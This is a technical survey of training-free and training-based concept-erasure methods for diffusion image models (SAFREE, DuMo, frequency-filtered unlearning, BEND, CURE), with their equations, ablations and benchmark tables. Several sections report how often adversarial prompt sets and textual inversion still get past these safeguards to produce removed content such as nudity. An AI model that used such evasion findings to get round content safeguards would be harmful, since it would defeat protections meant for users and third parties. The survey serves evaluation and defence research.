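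The two versions would affect safety quite differently. Suppose a low-frequency pattern that helps form the outline of a naked figure has a strength of 10 under the original prompt and 6 under the filtered one. The version in the prose would weaken it further. The equation would leave it unchanged and weaken patterns that have become stronger since the filtering, which might include the clothes that the model has started to draw instead. Real feature maps are less tidy, and a larger coefficient need not mean more of any particular thing, but the equation still looks more like a correction for image quality than a way to remove a concept. Yoon and colleagues, who borrow the idea from FreeU, do give quality as one motive, since they want to avoid smoothing away texture.

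The equation also leaves the comparison undefined. In the earlier 2 by 2 map, every coefficient was a real number. In larger maps, most Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, whose magnitude gives the strength of a pattern and whose angle gives its position. One complex number cannot be greater than another, so a program has to compare something else, such as their magnitudes or real parts, and the choice can change the result. For example, if F(q)ᵢ is 3 and F(p)ᵢ is 1 + 4i, their magnitudes are 3 and about 4.1, so comparing magnitudes leaves the filtered coefficient unchanged. Comparing their real parts, 3 and 1, weakens it.

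The equations also have a smaller gap. They set all high frequencies to zero with the mask and don't restore them before the inverse transform. Implemented literally, they would return a blurred feature map at every filtered step, so a working program must add the high frequencies back.

### What the software does

Yoon and colleagues say only that s is less than 1. A factor of 0.9 would be a slight adjustment and 0.2 a drastic one, so the omission is important for anyone trying to reproduce the method from the paper.

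eval-learn's *Unlearning Benchmark for Text-to-Image Models*, a toolkit for running and comparing removal methods, includes a SAFREE package. The toolkit is a separate project, so its settings are only indirect evidence of what Yoon and colleagues ran. In eval-learn's SAFREE documentation, latent re-attention is a FreeU-style filter on the U-Net's skip connections and backbone features. The default backbone factors are 1.0, which leaves the backbone unchanged. The skip factors are 0.9 for one block and 0.2 for another, so a coefficient of 8 would become 7.2 in the first and 1.6 in the second. FreeU itself multiplies by fixed factors and never compares two prompts. If the package does the same, it skips the comparison at the centre of the published equation.

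The documentation also differs from the paper on which band to weaken. The default filter type is "high", which eval-learn defines as suppressing high frequencies, while Yoon and colleagues mask the low ones. It's possible that the label is misleading and the code does the right thing, since FreeU's skip filter acts on low frequencies. Other settings disagree too:

- The paper's α is a threshold for flagging tokens. In eval-learn, alpha has the same value of 0.01 but multiplies the concept's text embedding.
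- The published step rule applies filtering up to a certain step. The toolkit's version acts on timesteps above 10.
- The toolkit supports the step rule only for nudity, Van Gogh and the illustrator Kelly McKernan, for which it is "calibrated". The published formula has nothing in it that depends on the concept.

The last difference suggests that the working rule contains constants missing from the paper. If so, the count of 5 to 7 steps may not hold in practice. Anyone reporting results for "SAFREE" should say which implementation they used and log which coefficients it changes.

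### Results on Stable Diffusion v1.4

Yoon and colleagues tested nudity removal on all five prompt sets. The table gives ASR as a percentage for SAFREE and some competing methods. RECE is a closed-form edit like UCE, while SA and MACE are training-based.

| Method | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 17.8 | 98.7 | 83.1 | 95.7 | 69.7 | – | 31.3 | 0.803 |
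| UCE | 10.3 | 66.7 | 33.1 | 86.7 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 0.805 |
| RECE | 6.4 | 38.1 | 13.4 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 37.6 | 30.9 | 0.787 |
| SLD-Max | 11.5 | 74.2 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 47.9 | 50.5 | 28.5 | 0.720 |
| SA | 6.2 | 62.3 | 32.9 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 55.0 | 30.6 | 0.776 |
| MACE | 2.3 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 52.2 | 29.4 | 0.711 |
| SAFREE | 3.4 | 38.4 | 11.4 | 58.5 | 28.2 | 36.4 | 31.1 | 0.790 |

Among the methods that need no training, SAFREE has the lowest ASR on four of the five sets, and RECE beats it only narrowly on the fifth, P4D. Yoon and colleagues overlook the P4D result when they describe SAFREE as ahead of every such method on every attack. SAFREE follows ordinary captions almost as well as the unaltered model, with a CLIP score 0.2 lower. MACE is safer on every set but departs much further from the original model and follows captions less well.

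With SAFREE, more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts and over a third of the P4D prompts still produce nudity. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge that prompts can get past SAFREE if they express the unwanted content very indirectly or build up to it in a chain of reasoning. This is to be expected, since the method looks for individual suspicious words.

SAFREE needs no preparation, but it makes every image slower to generate. In the 100-step timing test, an image took 9.85 seconds with SAFREE, compared with 6.78 seconds with UCE or ESD. UCE's one-second edit takes less time than SAFREE adds to a single image, and ESD's long training takes about as much time as SAFREE adds over 1,500 images. Needing no preparation is therefore an advantage mainly for operators who often change the list of concepts.

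SAFREE's delay of about 45% is hard to reconcile with the printed step rule, because computing a second set of features for only 5 to 7 steps in 100 should add little work. SLD-Max, which makes an additional prediction for the unsafe concept, took almost exactly as long. SAFREE's program may do extra work at every step, whether or not it uses the result.

### Removing an artist's style

In Yoon and colleagues' GPT-4o test, SAFREE lowered recognition of Van Gogh from 95% to 35%. CA, a training-based method, lowered it to 65%, RECE lowered it to 80%, and UCE made no difference. Random guessing among five names would give 20%. All the scores for removed artists are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test of only 20 images each. If so, scores of 35% and 65% would represent 7 and 13 images, and small differences between methods may mean little.

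The result was less clear for Kelly McKernan, whose style the unaltered model imitates less reliably. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% with SAFREE, and to 50% with either CA or the medium setting of SLD.

SAFREE also greatly changes images in other artists' styles. After it removed McKernan, the average LPIPS was 0.40 on prompts naming her and 0.39 on prompts naming the other artists. For RECE, the two values were 0.29 and 0.04. Yoon and colleagues reply that the other styles remain recognisable even though the images differ, and GPT-4o's answers mostly support them. Its accuracy on the other artists fell only from 83% to 78% in the McKernan test, and from 95% to 85% in the Van Gogh test. The flagging rule may contribute to these changes in the images, since a different artist's name can easily stand out from the other words in a short prompt.

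Yoon and colleagues did not test style removal with the Fourier step switched off, so their results don't show how much of the style removal comes from the projection and how much from the filter. Style removal would be the more interesting case for frequency filtering, because they expect low frequencies to carry an image's overall style and colour.

### How much of the gain comes from frequency filtering?

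For nudity, Yoon and colleagues did switch the parts on and off, using two of the five prompt sets. ASR is again a percentage.

| Configuration | P4D | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 98.7 | 95.7 | – | 31.3 |
| Flagged tokens replaced with empty text | 43.0 | 51.2 | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| Projection | 41.7 | 59.7 | 36.5 | 31.1 |
| Projection + step rule | 46.1 | 59.8 | 36.1 | 31.1 |
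| Projection + Fourier step | 41.0 | 58.8 | 42.2 | 30.7 |
| Projection + step rule + Fourier step | 38.4 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 31.1 |

Projection alone accounts for nearly all of the reduction in ASR. It lowers ASR by 57.0 percentage points on P4D, compared with 60.3 for the complete method, and by 36.0 points on MMA-Diffusion, compared with 37.2. Finding the right tokens may matter more than the projection, because blanking them out resulted in a lower ASR on MMA-Diffusion (51.2%) than the complete method did (58.5%).

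The Fourier step looks most useful when combined with the step rule, where it lowers ASR on P4D from 46.1% to 38.4% and barely worsens FID. But part of that reduction only offsets the 4.4 points that the step rule had added. When the Fourier step is added to projection without the rule, it lowers ASR by just 0.7 points. On MMA-Diffusion, it changes ASR by about one point either way. Frequency filtering therefore probably contributes between 1 and 8 points of the 60-point reduction on P4D, and about 1 point of the 37-point reduction on MMA-Diffusion.

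Even the 8-point difference is uncertain, because the table has no error bars. With 150 prompts, for example, a rate near 40% would have a standard error of about 4 points. Restricting the filter to fewer steps also had inconsistent effects. It slightly improved removal with the Fourier step active, lowering the rate from 41.0% to 38.4%, but made removal worse without the Fourier step. The two parts may interact in this way, but nothing in the design suggests that they would, and chance could produce differences of this size.

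Without the step rule, FID rises from 36.5 to 42.2 and the CLIP score falls from 31.1 to 30.7, presumably because the filter then acts on every denoising step. eval-learn's default range for re-attention without the rule, from −1 to 1,001, also covers all the noise levels. For custom concepts, the toolkit turns the step rule off and leaves the Fourier step on, which is the combination with the worst FID in the table. Users who want to remove a concept of their own should at least compare results with the Fourier step on and off.

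The Fourier step also did not improve image quality by the available measures, although it was meant to protect texture. FID rose whenever Yoon and colleagues added it, though only from 36.1 to 36.4 with the step rule in place. This FID measures distance from the unaltered model's images, so it could miss a real improvement in texture. A test with human viewers might have shown whether there was one.

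Other researchers seem to regard the projection as the essential part of SAFREE. *EGLOCE* (2026), a removal method that adjusts the latent during generation, and *When Safety Collides* (2026), a study of conflicts between categories of harmful content, both describe SAFREE as a projection of the prompt's embeddings and do not mention its reweighting of frequencies.

The ablation also can't show whether low frequencies are the right ones to weaken. To test this, Yoon and colleagues would have had to keep the projection and the step rule fixed and apply the same factor to the high band or to randomly chosen coefficients. If those versions lowered ASR by a similar amount, the benefit would come from disturbing the features in general. Another run with FreeU's fixed factors would show whether comparing the two prompts helps.

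## Training a model to forget in chosen frequencies

SAFREE's mask is not learned, so it treats every concept alike. Training can adapt the change to the concept, and researchers have steered it towards chosen frequencies in two ways. In *DuMo*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) train an add-on for the part of the U-Net that seems to carry fine detail, aiming to change high frequencies and spare low ones. Park and Park (2025) aim for the reverse in *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning*, using a Fourier mask to exclude high-frequency errors from the training loss.

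DuMo removes concepts, while Park and Park's method removes the influence of particular training images, such as one person's photograph, and should leave the model able to generate similar pictures.

### An eraser on the skip connections

Han and colleagues argue that earlier methods change the backbone, and with it the low-frequency structure of images that have nothing to do with the concept. The argument relies on FreeU's finding that skip features hold mostly high frequencies. DuMo accordingly freezes the whole U-Net and builds an eraser from a copy of its encoder half. The copy receives the same latent, noise level and prompt as the original. Its outputs pass through small layers whose weights start at zero, and DuMo adds them to the original skip features:

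skip′ = skip + m · e

Here e is the eraser's output and m is a weight that depends on the layer and the denoising step. Since e is zero when training begins, the model starts out unchanged. The decoder always has the original skip features.

DuMo uses no Fourier transform, and its training objective has no frequency term. The objective comes from ESD, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of safety in fast image generators, lists several later fine-tuning methods that reuse it:

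loss = ‖ε′(concept) − [ε(empty) − η · (ε(concept) − ε(empty))]‖²

The frozen model makes the predictions ε, and the model with the eraser makes ε′. The strength η sets how far the new prediction should move away from the concept, so the training in effect builds a negative prompt into the model. In the earlier example, the predicted noise for one entry of the latent is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. With η = 0, the eraser learns to output 0.20, as if the prompt were empty. With η = 1, it learns to output 0.10. If the prediction for the empty prompt stays at 0.20, guidance at 7.5 then gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 before training.

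To erase artists and cartoon characters, Han and colleagues train only the eraser's cross-attention weights. To erase nudity, they train all of its weights, because the model has to put clothes on the figure, which changes how parts of the image relate to each other.

Restricting the eraser to skip connections does not keep its changes out of the backbone. The output of each decoder stage becomes the backbone input of the next, so a change to a deep skip connection soon reaches the backbone. The eraser also has 13 outputs, although Stable Diffusion has only 12 skip connections. ControlNet, the image-control method whose design DuMo follows, sends its thirteenth output to the bottleneck. DuMo probably does the same, which would change the backbone directly.

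### Which layers and steps do the work

After training the eraser, Han and colleagues learn the weights m. They divide the 1,000 noise levels into 20 groups and give each group one weight per output, for a total of 260 weights, all starting at 1. This second round of training combines the same erasing loss with a preservation loss, which penalises any change in the prediction for an empty prompt.

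To see what the eraser's different parts do, they switched on its outputs one group at a time while removing Van Gogh's style, and judged the results by eye. From deep to shallow, the four layer groups contained 1, 3, 1 and 8 outputs. The single output in group 3 strongly affected style and detail, group 2 had some effect, and the eight outputs in group 4 had almost none. Among the four groups of denoising steps, the first mainly changed structure, while the second and third changed style and detail. The learned weights were consistent with these results, as they were largest in layer group 3 and step group 2 and zero in layer group 4.

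These results fit poorly with the idea that DuMo works on high frequencies. The eight shallow outputs include every skip connection with a grid of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64, the sizes that can hold the finest patterns. DuMo removes Van Gogh's style on grids of 16 by 16 and smaller, where even the finest pattern spans about 64 pixels. The decoder can still turn this coarse signal into a change of brushwork.

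Schaerf and colleagues also found nearly the opposite of DuMo's division of roles between the skip connections and the backbone. When they replaced one image's skip features with another's, a single connection on a 16 by 16 grid transferred the layout of the foreground, and that connection and its neighbour together determined the layout of the whole image. Style came through the backbone. Judging by the numbering in both papers, that connection is in DuMo's layer group 3. Both findings can hold, because replacing features shows what a connection normally carries, while a trained eraser can send a new signal through it. But DuMo's most effective output then acts on a connection that carries layout, so the output's position in the network can't be what protects the layout.

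### Nudity, cartoon characters and painters

For the nudity test, Han and colleagues generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet found. NudeNet's categories include feet, bellies and armpits, so the table also gives the total for breasts, genitals and buttocks alone. SPM and SDD are training-based methods.

| Method | All parts | Breasts, genitals, buttocks | CLIP | FID |
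|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 646 | 304 | 31.3 | – |
| UCE | 186 | 75 | 31.3 | 1.82 |
| MACE | 102 | 26 | 29.3 | 7.46 |
| RECE | 66 | 18 | 31.0 | 2.82 |
| SPM | 56 | 18 | 30.5 | 4.42 |
| SDD | 41 | 20 | 30.1 | 4.11 |
| DuMo | 34 | 13 | 30.9 | 2.06 |

DuMo has the lowest count and stays close to the unaltered model on harmless captions. But it leads RECE and SPM by only five detections in the more explicit categories, which could be chance. For genitals alone, NudeNet found 10 instances with DuMo, compared with 4 for RECE and 3 for MACE.

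These FID values probably measure the distance from the unaltered model's images, although Han and colleagues describe a comparison with real ones. They report 3.73 for ESD, whereas Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, got 15.4 when they compared ESD's images with real COCO photographs. If so, the table counts against the argument about the backbone, because UCE edits cross-attention weights throughout the U-Net yet changes ordinary images slightly less than DuMo does. However, UCE also removes much less nudity.

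The other tests used LPIPS to measure how much images changed after removal. When DuMo removed Snoopy, the average was 0.497 on Snoopy prompts and 0.071 on prompts for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu. Han and colleagues use the difference as their overall score, which was 0.425 for DuMo, 0.329 for SPM and 0.223 for UCE. To remove several characters at once, DuMo adds up the outputs of separate erasers. The score did not fall with three characters removed (0.444), but LPIPS on Pikachu prompts, which should stay low, rose from 0.046 with one eraser to 0.122 with three.

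After DuMo removed Van Gogh's style, LPIPS was 0.383 on his prompts and 0.025 on those of four other painters. For Rembrandt, the values were 0.458 and 0.043. These results are good evidence that DuMo leaves other painters' styles alone, but weaker evidence that it removes the target style. UCE again scored 0.25 on Van Gogh prompts, as it did when GPT-4o could still recognise the style. DuMo changes the images more than UCE does, but it would take a recognition test to show that the change removes the style.

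None of these tests used adversarial prompts, so DuMo's 34 detections are not comparable with SAFREE's results on P4D or MMA-Diffusion.

### What the ablation supports

Han and colleagues also tested the parts of DuMo separately on Van Gogh.

| Configuration | LPIPS, Van Gogh | LPIPS, other painters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the encoder's cross-attention | 0.370 | 0.240 | 0.130 |
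| Eraser alone | 0.459 | 0.033 | 0.426 |
| Eraser + step weights | 0.338 | 0.020 | 0.318 |
| Eraser + layer weights | 0.194 | 0.010 | 0.184 |
| Eraser + both | 0.383 | 0.025 | 0.358 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the eraser. Adding the learned weights lowers the paper's own overall score from 0.426 to 0.358, because the images in Van Gogh's style change less while the result for the other painters improves by only 0.008. Han and colleagues defend the weights with example images in which the structure survives better. They may be right, since LPIPS rises with any change to a Van Gogh image, including damage to its layout.

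The eraser acts in a different place from the fine-tuned encoder, and it adds to the original features instead of replacing them. Either difference could explain why it does better, so the comparison with fine-tuning doesn't show that leaving the backbone alone helps. Attaching the same eraser to the backbone would separate the two explanations.

### Filtering the training loss

Park and Park start from methods that make a model worse at denoising the images it should forget. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the usual training loss for those images. SISS, a stronger method, combines this with ordinary training on images the model should keep. Such methods often damage the output, because a model pushed away from the correct prediction at every frequency produces noise and broken texture as well as a different face.

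Their remedy is to filter the error before squaring it:

loss = ‖IFFT(β ⊙ FFT(predicted noise − true noise))‖²

The mask β is 1 for frequencies below a cutoff of about 0.15 and 0 above it. The model still receives the complete noisy image, and only the error passes through the filter. If the error has a strength of 2 in a low-frequency pattern and 1 in a high-frequency one, the ordinary loss is proportional to 4 + 1 = 5 and the filtered loss to 4. The filtered loss doesn't directly push the model's high-frequency prediction to change, but that prediction may still shift because all frequencies share the same weights.

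Park and Park also restrict the noise levels used for forgetting. Earlier studies suggest that an image's general kind of content is settled at around level 750, and the particular training image it will resemble at around 250. For a face generator without prompts, they train on levels 250 to 750. For Stable Diffusion, they use only levels 750 to 1,000, the start of generation, because a memorised prompt influences the image most there.

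### A theorem that fits any band

In the theoretical argument, D is the total change that forgetting makes to the model's predictions over the whole course of generation. The part of D inside the selected frequencies or noise levels counts as forgetting, and the part outside counts as damage. A method's utility is the inside part minus β times the outside part, where β is now the penalty on damage.

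Park and Park then make two assumptions. Compared with unrestricted training, selective training changes predictions inside the region by a factor of at least μ ≥ 1, and outside it by a factor of at most ν ≤ 1 (they write η for ν). If λ is the share of the unrestricted method's change that falls outside, utility improves by at least

[(μ² − 1)(1 − λ) + β(1 − ν²)λ] · D

The measured μ² for the low-pass filter is 1.24. With invented values of λ = 0.5, ν² = 0.5 and β = 1, the improvement is at least (0.12 + 0.25)D = 0.37D.

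The proof is sound, but its result follows almost entirely from the assumptions. It also doesn't help in choosing a band, because any change inside the selected region counts as forgetting. The measured μ² was 1.39 for a high-pass filter and 13.4 for a mid-pass filter, so both satisfy the assumption about μ by a wider margin than the low-pass filter does, yet both gave worse images. The evidence for the assumption about ν is indirect, since Park and Park compared selective models with one another across regions, not with the unrestricted method.

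### Results for memorised images

In the main test, Park and Park removed six celebrity faces from a generator trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of portraits. They added noise to each face, let the altered model reconstruct it, and measured the result's similarity to the original with SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images. A lower score is better, but a ruined image also scores low, so they added an automatic aesthetic score.

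Selective training barely changed SSCD for SISS, from 0.336 to 0.345 at noise level 250 and from 0.299 to 0.282 at level 500. The aesthetic score rose from 4.09 to 5.52 at level 250 and from 4.85 to 6.10 at level 500. FID on retained images was slightly worse, at 23.7 instead of 23.4. Selective training therefore mainly improved image quality, with about the same level of forgetting. Gradient ascent remained unusable, with an FID above 350 with or without selective training.

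Unlike the SAFREE ablation, this work includes a comparison of bands:

| Band used for forgetting | SSCD, level 250 | Aesthetic, level 250 | SSCD, level 500 | Aesthetic, level 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.331 | 5.55 | 0.264 | 5.90 |
| Middle | 0.364 | 4.37 | 0.329 | 5.04 |
| High | 0.379 | 4.14 | 0.227 | 4.67 |

The low band gives the best images in both tests. The high band has a lower SSCD at level 500, but its poor aesthetic score suggests that damage to the images accounts for some of the difference.

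Park and Park removed 45 memorised images from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Selective training succeeded more often and in fewer steps than plain SISS. The gains were smaller in Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer model, where SSCD fell by about 14% with almost no change in quality.

### Letting a search choose the band

Park and Park set their mask by hand, whereas *BEND* (Leghettas and Püschel, 2026) uses a search to choose the frequency weights. Its loss has one weight for each of seven bands and an eighth parameter that shifts emphasis between noise levels. The search tries a setting, runs a short round of forgetting, and scores the images the resulting model generates. Leghettas and Püschel ran it separately on each half of a set of 48 memorised images, starting from equal weights. On both halves, the first step cut the weights of the two finest bands to between a tenth and a hundredth of the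 coarsest band's weight, or less. This is good independent support for a low-frequency loss in data removal.

BEND's training steers the output for a memorised prompt towards the average of about 66 other images that the model generates for the same prompt. This average is blurry, so matching it at every frequency teaches the model to blur. A loss that ignores fine detail lets the model learn the average composition and still generate sharp images.

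In the experiments, the filter accounts for most of the quality gain, and searching for weights adds little. With the averaged target and an ordinary loss, SSCD fell from 0.770 to 0.068, but CLIP-IQA, an automatic quality score, also fell, from 0.79 to 0.68. A hand-set low-pass filter brought CLIP-IQA back to 0.79, with an SSCD of 0.082. The searched weights raised CLIP-IQA to 0.81, with an SSCD of 0.084.

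Filtering did not help with every target. The competing method ReTrack often steers the model towards a near-copy of the memorised image. Applying a low-pass filter to ReTrack's target raised quality from 0.64 to 0.77 but worsened the forgetting score from 0.094 to 0.172, and copies reappeared for one to six of the 48 images. The filtered models also followed their prompts less well than the original model. When BEND fails, it tends to produce a sharp picture of the wrong thing, which CLIP-IQA scores highly.

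### What may carry over to concepts

The low frequencies of a memorised image largely identify it because its composition is fixed. Images containing nudity vary in composition, so the success of a low-frequency loss on copied images is weak evidence that it would pick out a concept such as nudity.

The protection of fine detail is more likely to carry over. The filter works with any squared error between noise predictions, including the ESD loss that DuMo uses. In one small test by Park and Park with Ring-A-Bell prompts, their selective version of SISS removed nudity faster and more completely than plain SISS. The test does not establish how much of the gain came from the frequency filter rather than the choice of noise levels.

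### Why the methods can disagree about low frequencies

DuMo tries to spare low frequencies, while SAFREE weakens them. These aims need not conflict, because they apply to different features at different times. SAFREE weakens coefficients in a feature map after filtering the prompt, so the low frequencies it reduces should belong to a picture suspected of containing unwanted content. DuMo's eraser is present for every prompt, and sparing low frequencies is meant to protect harmless pictures. A method could reasonably do both by changing low frequencies strongly for flagged prompts and leaving them unchanged for the rest.

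Park and Park change low frequencies for a different reason. They want to remove the composition of a memorised photograph, whereas someone removing nudity usually wants to keep the composition and add clothes.

An experiment could test whether frequency matters in DuMo. Researchers could train the same eraser on the skip connections and on the backbone, each time with a low-pass, a high-pass and an unfiltered version of the ESD loss, and adjust η until all six versions remove the concept equally well. If the skip connections protect harmless images under every filter, the position of the eraser matters and the frequency account is unnecessary. If the high-pass versions do less damage in both positions, DuMo's explanation is right. The targets should include a texture such as fur, a concept defined by its outline, and nudity, since the best band may differ among them. An artist's style would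 be a poor choice as the only target. *SharedSAE* (2026), a study of features inside diffusion models, points out that a style is spread over colour, lighting, texture, contour and composition.

### When the overall shape carries the concept

A method that left low frequencies unchanged would struggle to remove concepts recognisable from their outline. Removing Snoopy might change the line work and shading but leave a white dog with black ears in the same pose. This could still score as a success on LPIPS. Shrinking or blurring the images before showing them to a person or a classifier would reveal the problem, because both discard fine detail and keep the shape.

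Nudity seems to depend partly on shape. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "naked woman" for the first five of 50 denoising steps and an empty prompt for the rest. The model could still produce explicit nudity, and NudeNet's score kept rising after the prompt was removed. The latent contains little fine detail after five steps, so its coarse content must have been enough for the model to fill in the rest.

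They also trained ESD on different parts of the denoising process. UnlearnDiffAtk supplied the adversarial prompts.

| Steps used in training | Nudity detections removed | ASR, adversarial prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.2% | 73.7% | 15.4 |
| First 70% | 90.4% | 57.7% | 69.7 |
| Last 70% | 85.9% | 80.9% | 15.2 |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that training should avoid the early steps, where it ruins the image's structure, and the FID of 69.7 supports this. But leaving out the early steps also made the model easier to attack, as one would expect if coarse structure carries part of the concept. The lower ASR of the model trained on early steps may partly reflect ruined images, so we can't tell from the table how much real protection was lost.

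### Training cost

The Fourier filter itself adds little time to training and none to image generation. For Park and Park, it lengthened each pass over the training data by 6%, from 8.51 to 9.02 seconds. BEND's final training run takes 39 to 49 minutes for all 48 images on one graphics processor, but searching for a set of weights takes about 35 hours of processor time. Since a hand-set filter gets most of the benefit, the search is hard to justify for a single removal job.

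DuMo takes more computation to run because its eraser is a second encoder that operates at every denoising step, and each additional concept needs another eraser. Han and colleagues have released trained erasers for the concepts in their tests, but their code repository still lists the training code as "coming soon". Anyone who wants to remove a different concept would have to write the training code from the published description.

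## Removing singular directions from attention weights

Singular directions can identify a concept without the additional guidance that a frequency filter requires, because they lie in the space of text embeddings, where "nude" and "clothed" have different positions. Two training-free methods use singular value decomposition to find these directions. CURE decomposes the embeddings of prompts about the concept, then edits the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. Spectral Nullification decomposes the OV matrix of each attention head and deletes the components that respond most to the concept.

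### How CURE weights the directions of a concept

*CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) starts with prompts for the concept to forget. The text encoder turns the prompts into token embeddings, which become the columns of a matrix. Singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a set of directions in embedding space, which form the columns of a second matrix, U_f. The first direction accounts for as much of the embeddings as any single direction can, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of the rest.

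SAFREE's projection removes every direction its keywords span. Das Biswas and colleagues consider this too blunt, because strong directions tend to hold the main part of a concept while weak ones may hold incidental associations. They give each direction an energy share,

rᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

and use it to decide how much of the direction to remove:

f(r; α) = αr / ((α − 1)r + 1)

α sets the strength of the edit, and f is the fraction of an embedding's component along a given direction that the edit removes. Suppose a concept has three directions with energy shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For the first direction, f is 1.4 / 1.7 = 0.82 at α = 2 and 3.5 / 3.8 = 0.92 at α = 5.

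| Energy share r | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1 |

Raising α mostly affects the weaker directions. Raising it from 2 to 5 adds 0.10 to the weight of the strongest direction and 0.22 to that of the second. Equivalently, α multiplies the odds, since f / (1 − f) = α · r / (1 − r).

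Das Biswas and colleagues removed "cat" and "feline" at different strengths and checked the effect on eight other animals, including tigers, lions and dogs. They used GPT-4o to identify what each image showed.

| α | Cats still recognised | Other animals recognised | LPIPS, other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 96% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 8% | 94% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 6% | 86% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0% | 86% | 0.30 |
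| 1,000 | 0% | 85% | 0.31 |
| ∞ | 0% | 52% | 0.34 |

The paper uses α = 2 for most concepts and α = 5 for nudity and other unsafe content. In this test, raising α from 2 to 5 removed few additional cats and lowered the score on the other animals by eight percentage points.

The last two rows show that much of the collateral damage comes from removing the weakest directions. At α = 1,000, a direction with 1% of the energy already has a weight of 0.91, and one with 0.1% has a weight of 0.50. Raising α to infinity therefore mainly changes the weights of the weakest directions, yet recognition of the other animals falls from 85% to 52%. These directions contribute almost nothing to the description of a cat but evidently matter for animals in general. This is good evidence for weighting directions by energy instead of removing them all.

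### Protecting related concepts

CURE can also take a list of concepts to keep. It decomposes their embeddings in the same way, which gives two weighted projectors, P_f for the concepts to forget and P_r for those to retain. The combined edit is

P_unlearn = I − (P_f − P_f P_r)

The term P_f P_r puts back the part of the removal that overlaps with the retained concepts. CURE then multiplies the edit into the weights of each cross-attention layer:

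W_k → W_k · P_unlearn and W_v → W_v · P_unlearn

From then on, every prompt passes through the edit automatically and image generation takes no longer than before.

The two-dimensional example from the section on projection shows how protecting a word can leave part of the concept in place. The concept direction was c = (0.6, 0.8), and removing it moved a harmless word at (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). If the harmless word is on the retain list, each list has only one direction, so both energy shares and both weights are 1 for any value of α. The combined edit then leaves (1, 0) unchanged, but it only shortens the concept from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.22, 0.29), which is 36% of its former length, without changing its direction. That fraction is the square of the overlap between the two words, 0.6². A retained word with an overlap of 0.9 would leave 81% of the concept in place.

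Protection is also incomplete when there are several retained concepts, because P_r uses the same weighting. At α = 2, a retained direction with a tenth of the energy gets a weight of only 0.18. A long retain list could therefore protect its most common features well but leave rarer ones almost unprotected.

Das Biswas and colleagues ran their main tests without a retain list, which reduces the combined edit to I − P_f. The results below therefore come from weighted removal alone and provide little evidence about the protective half of the formula.

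### CURE's results

On the I2P prompts, CURE reduced the number of exposed body parts detected by NudeNet from 646 to 11. In DuMo's test, the count fell from 646 to 34. On COCO captions, CURE had a CLIP score of 31.18, compared with about 31.3 for the unaltered model in similar tests. Its FID was 1.44, measured against the unaltered model's images. The edit took about two seconds and changed 2.23% of the model's weights.

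Das Biswas and colleagues also removed eleven unsafe concepts, from "hate" to "blood", and used a classifier to judge images from all the I2P categories. The share judged inappropriate fell from 35.6% to 10.2%, compared with 12.2% for ESD and 15.6% for UCE. They describe CURE as better than every other method here, which is true overall, but ESD did better on hate (3.5% against CURE's 7.4%), harassment and illegal activity. CURE's largest advantage over ESD was on sexual images (7.6% against 16.4%).

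CURE works only on concepts that a short text can describe well. Das Biswas and colleagues note that this limits misuse, such as removing an unknown watermark, though it also limits legitimate use. They acknowledge that strongly adversarial prompts can still make the model generate some of the removed content.

### A less favourable retest

In *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested CURE on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 10,000 varied prompts for each concept. They also measured how often nine related concepts still appeared when prompted. For nudity, which has no obvious related concepts, they used concepts with nearby text embeddings.

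| Concepts | Target detected, before | Target detected, after | Neighbours detected, before | Neighbours detected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painters' styles | 65.5% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 58.7% |
| Fictional characters | 85.5% | 46.3% | 66.3% | 58.3% |
| Celebrities | 68.5% | 48.2% | 62.1% | 58.9% |
| Nudity | 37.7% | 26.3% | 60.9% | 57.4% |

CURE did little damage in this test, but it also left most of each concept in place. Nudity still appeared for 59% of the adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, down from 73%, and for 98% of the prompts in each of the MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk sets. CURE did better against textual inversion, an attack that searches for a new embedding to bring the concept back. It succeeded 32% of the time against CURE, compared with 51% against UCE and 64% against ESD.

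The gap between the two papers' results is too large to be due to chance. Part of it may come from the retain list, since Moon and colleagues used 54 prompts about neighbouring concepts in every category except nudity. In a separate experiment on Pikachu, they built an edit of the same general form from text embeddings and varied the length of the list. With no retained prompts, the edit removed Pikachu almost completely but badly damaged neighbouring concepts. Pikachu soon reappeared as the list grew, as we would expect from the two-dimensional example when the retained characters overlap with the target.

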